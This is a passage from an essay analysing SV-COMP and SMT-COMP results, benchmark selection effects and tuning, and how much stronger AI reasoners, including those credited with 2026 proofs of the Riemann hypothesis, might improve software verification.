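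Some of the answers were wrong. AProVE produced a faulty termination proof for one of Endrullis's systems, and another prover, NTI, had a bug. On one integer transition system, VeryMax and KoAT gave conflicting answers, which the organisers could not resolve. Counting answers therefore slightly overstates what the tools have settled unless a separate program checks the proofs. Wrong answers are rare among the leading tools at SV-COMP. The overall winner, UAutomizer, gave 10 wrong answers and 16,550 confirmed correct ones.

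### SMT solvers and formulas that nobody has settled

SMT-COMP, the annual competition for SMT solvers, allows 20 minutes per formula, and its results differ fairly clearly between decidable and undecidable classes. Formulas about equality with no "for every" statements are decidable, and Yices 2 settled all 3,821 in the competition, according to SMT-COMP's *QF_Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025). Linear arithmetic without such statements is also decidable, but in *QF_Equality_LinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025) the best solver failed on 138 of 1,936 formulas, mostly because it ran out of time. A solver with enough time and memory could settle all of them.

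The solvers did much worse on formulas with "for every" statements. The solver cvc5 won three large divisions of such formulas. It settled 66% of the 10,232 formulas with nonlinear arithmetic in *Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), 58% of the 8,931 with machine arithmetic in *Equality_MachineArith (Single Query Track)* (2025), and only 39% of the 4,426 with no arithmetic in *Equality (Single Query Track)* (2025).

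A smaller set shows that a solver's failure can be poor evidence of whether a stronger reasoner would succeed. The 300 formulas in *AUFNIRA (Single Query Track)* (2025) combine "for every" statements with arrays, unspecified functions and nonlinear arithmetic. cvc5 settled 53 of them. The results list 56 formulas as unsatisfiable and two as satisfiable, so the virtual best solver settled at most 58. Nobody has established the answer for the other 242. Some may have short proofs that every solver misses, and others may be out of reach of any method.

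More time would probably help only a little. The solver cvc5 settled 33 formulas within 24 seconds, and allowing 50 times as long added only 20 more.

Progress from year to year looks steady but slow. For nonlinear arithmetic without "for every" statements, Yices 2 settled 426 of 631 formulas in *QF_Equality_NonLinearArith (Single Query Track)* (2024) and 450 of 631 in the same division in 2025. The organisers raised the memory limit by half, but this can hardly explain the gain, because Yices 2 ran out of memory on only one formula in 2024. The formulas may not be the same in both years.

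### What competition results can and cannot show

The choice of tasks affects all these figures. Every SV-COMP task comes with an expected answer, so the set leaves out programs whose behaviour nobody understands. For example, a program that searches for three cubes summing to 114 could not be included until someone settled whether such cubes exist. Missing axioms are therefore unlikely to explain many failures at SV-COMP, and its results cannot show how common such failures are elsewhere.

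SMT-COMP keeps formulas with unknown answers but removes easy ones. Winterer, Jonáš and Kolárik (2026), in *21st International Satisfiability Modulo Theories Competition (SMT-COMP 2026)*, explain that the organisers drop any formula that every solver settled in under a second in earlier competitions. They also sample large collections, so a logic with 11,000 formulas contributes only 1,500. This keeps the competition manageable, but solvers succeed less often in it than on the queries users send. The organisers reduced the samples for 2026, so comparing overall success rates with 2025 would be misleading.

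Task sets also grow, so a tool can do better on the old tasks and still settle a smaller share of the total. SV-COMP went from 33,353 C tasks in 2025 to 36,402 in 2026, and the number of tasks for Intel's TDX module rose from 146 to 836.

Tuning has the opposite effect. Before the final run, SV-COMP's organisers repeatedly run the tools on the tasks and show developers the results so they can fix problems. In 2026 this training phase took 53 years of processor time, while one complete run of all the tools took nine. The final scores probably overstate how well the tools would do on unfamiliar programs.

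Short time limits make it hard to tell a slow method from a weak one. A company that wants to verify one important program can let a tool run for days.

A fair measure of progress would require running each year's tools on the same tasks, including some their developers had never seen. SV-COMP's reruns of old tools come closest to this, but the old tools are at a disadvantage because nobody adapts them to new tasks.

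### Famous problems that AI solved in 2026

The room for improvement looks very different in mathematics. In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. A month earlier, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as Scott Aaronson describes in his October post "The Mathocalypse". The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is at least as hard as solving SAT. Both proofs have versions in Lean.

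Before the proof, nobody could rule out that the Riemann hypothesis was true but independent of the usual axioms. The proof shows that Lean's axioms are enough, and that generations of mathematicians had missed an argument that a computer can check. These problems clearly left a lot of room for a stronger reasoner.

It is harder to say how typical these successes are, because successes attract more attention than failures. Lists of problems drawn up in advance are better evidence. Between January and the end of October, mathematicians settled about two-thirds of the open questions on Grechuk's list of equations, and the list of six-state holdouts also shrank quickly. AI helped with both.

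But some of these questions had received little attention before, and the Collatz problem, the search for 114 and Antihydra were all still open in early December. The results show that many old failures were due to limited search or ingenuity, but we can't tell from them which of the remaining failures have the same cause.

### Is there less room in everyday verification?

One good reason to expect smaller gains on ordinary software is that fewer problems remain unsolved. A perfect termination prover would settle at most 17% more of SV-COMP's termination tasks than PROTON did. Z3 already settles nearly all the queries from finished verification projects.

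The second is that ordinary programs seldom depend on deep mathematics. When tools fail, it is often because the program is large or uses a complicated data structure or a language feature that the tool does not support. A few months of engineering might help with these problems, but it isn't obvious that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis would help much.

Experiments partly support this view. Once UAutomizer had several minutes per program, language models helped it settle hardly any additional programs. Golem's results also fit this view, since they show that a tool can improve enormously without settling much that is new.

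But these figures are mostly shares of all tasks, including the many that tools already settle. Grechuk's list contains only failures, so a fair comparison should too. PROTON missed 47 of the 358 terminating programs in Li and colleagues' test, and the language-model system Rainfall proved that 35 of those 47 terminate. That is 74%, slightly more than the share of Grechuk's questions that mathematicians settled. Each program had only one loop, so the result may not carry over to larger software. But it shows that a low failure rate does not mean the remaining failures are hard.

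The argument is also weaker outside termination. The best tools fail to settle 44% of the reachability tasks and 56% of those about software systems. These tasks have expected answers, so someone usually had a reason to believe each answer, and a stronger reasoner could often turn that reason into a proof. It is unclear how much of the possible improvement depends on better reasoning and how much on better engineering, though a language model that can write code might help with both.

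Competitions also leave out software that nobody tries to verify. Engineers often have to do a lot of work to adapt even the programs they do verify to suit the tools. A stronger reasoner could save much of that work even if it solved few more benchmark tasks, and could make it worthwhile to verify programs that people now only test.
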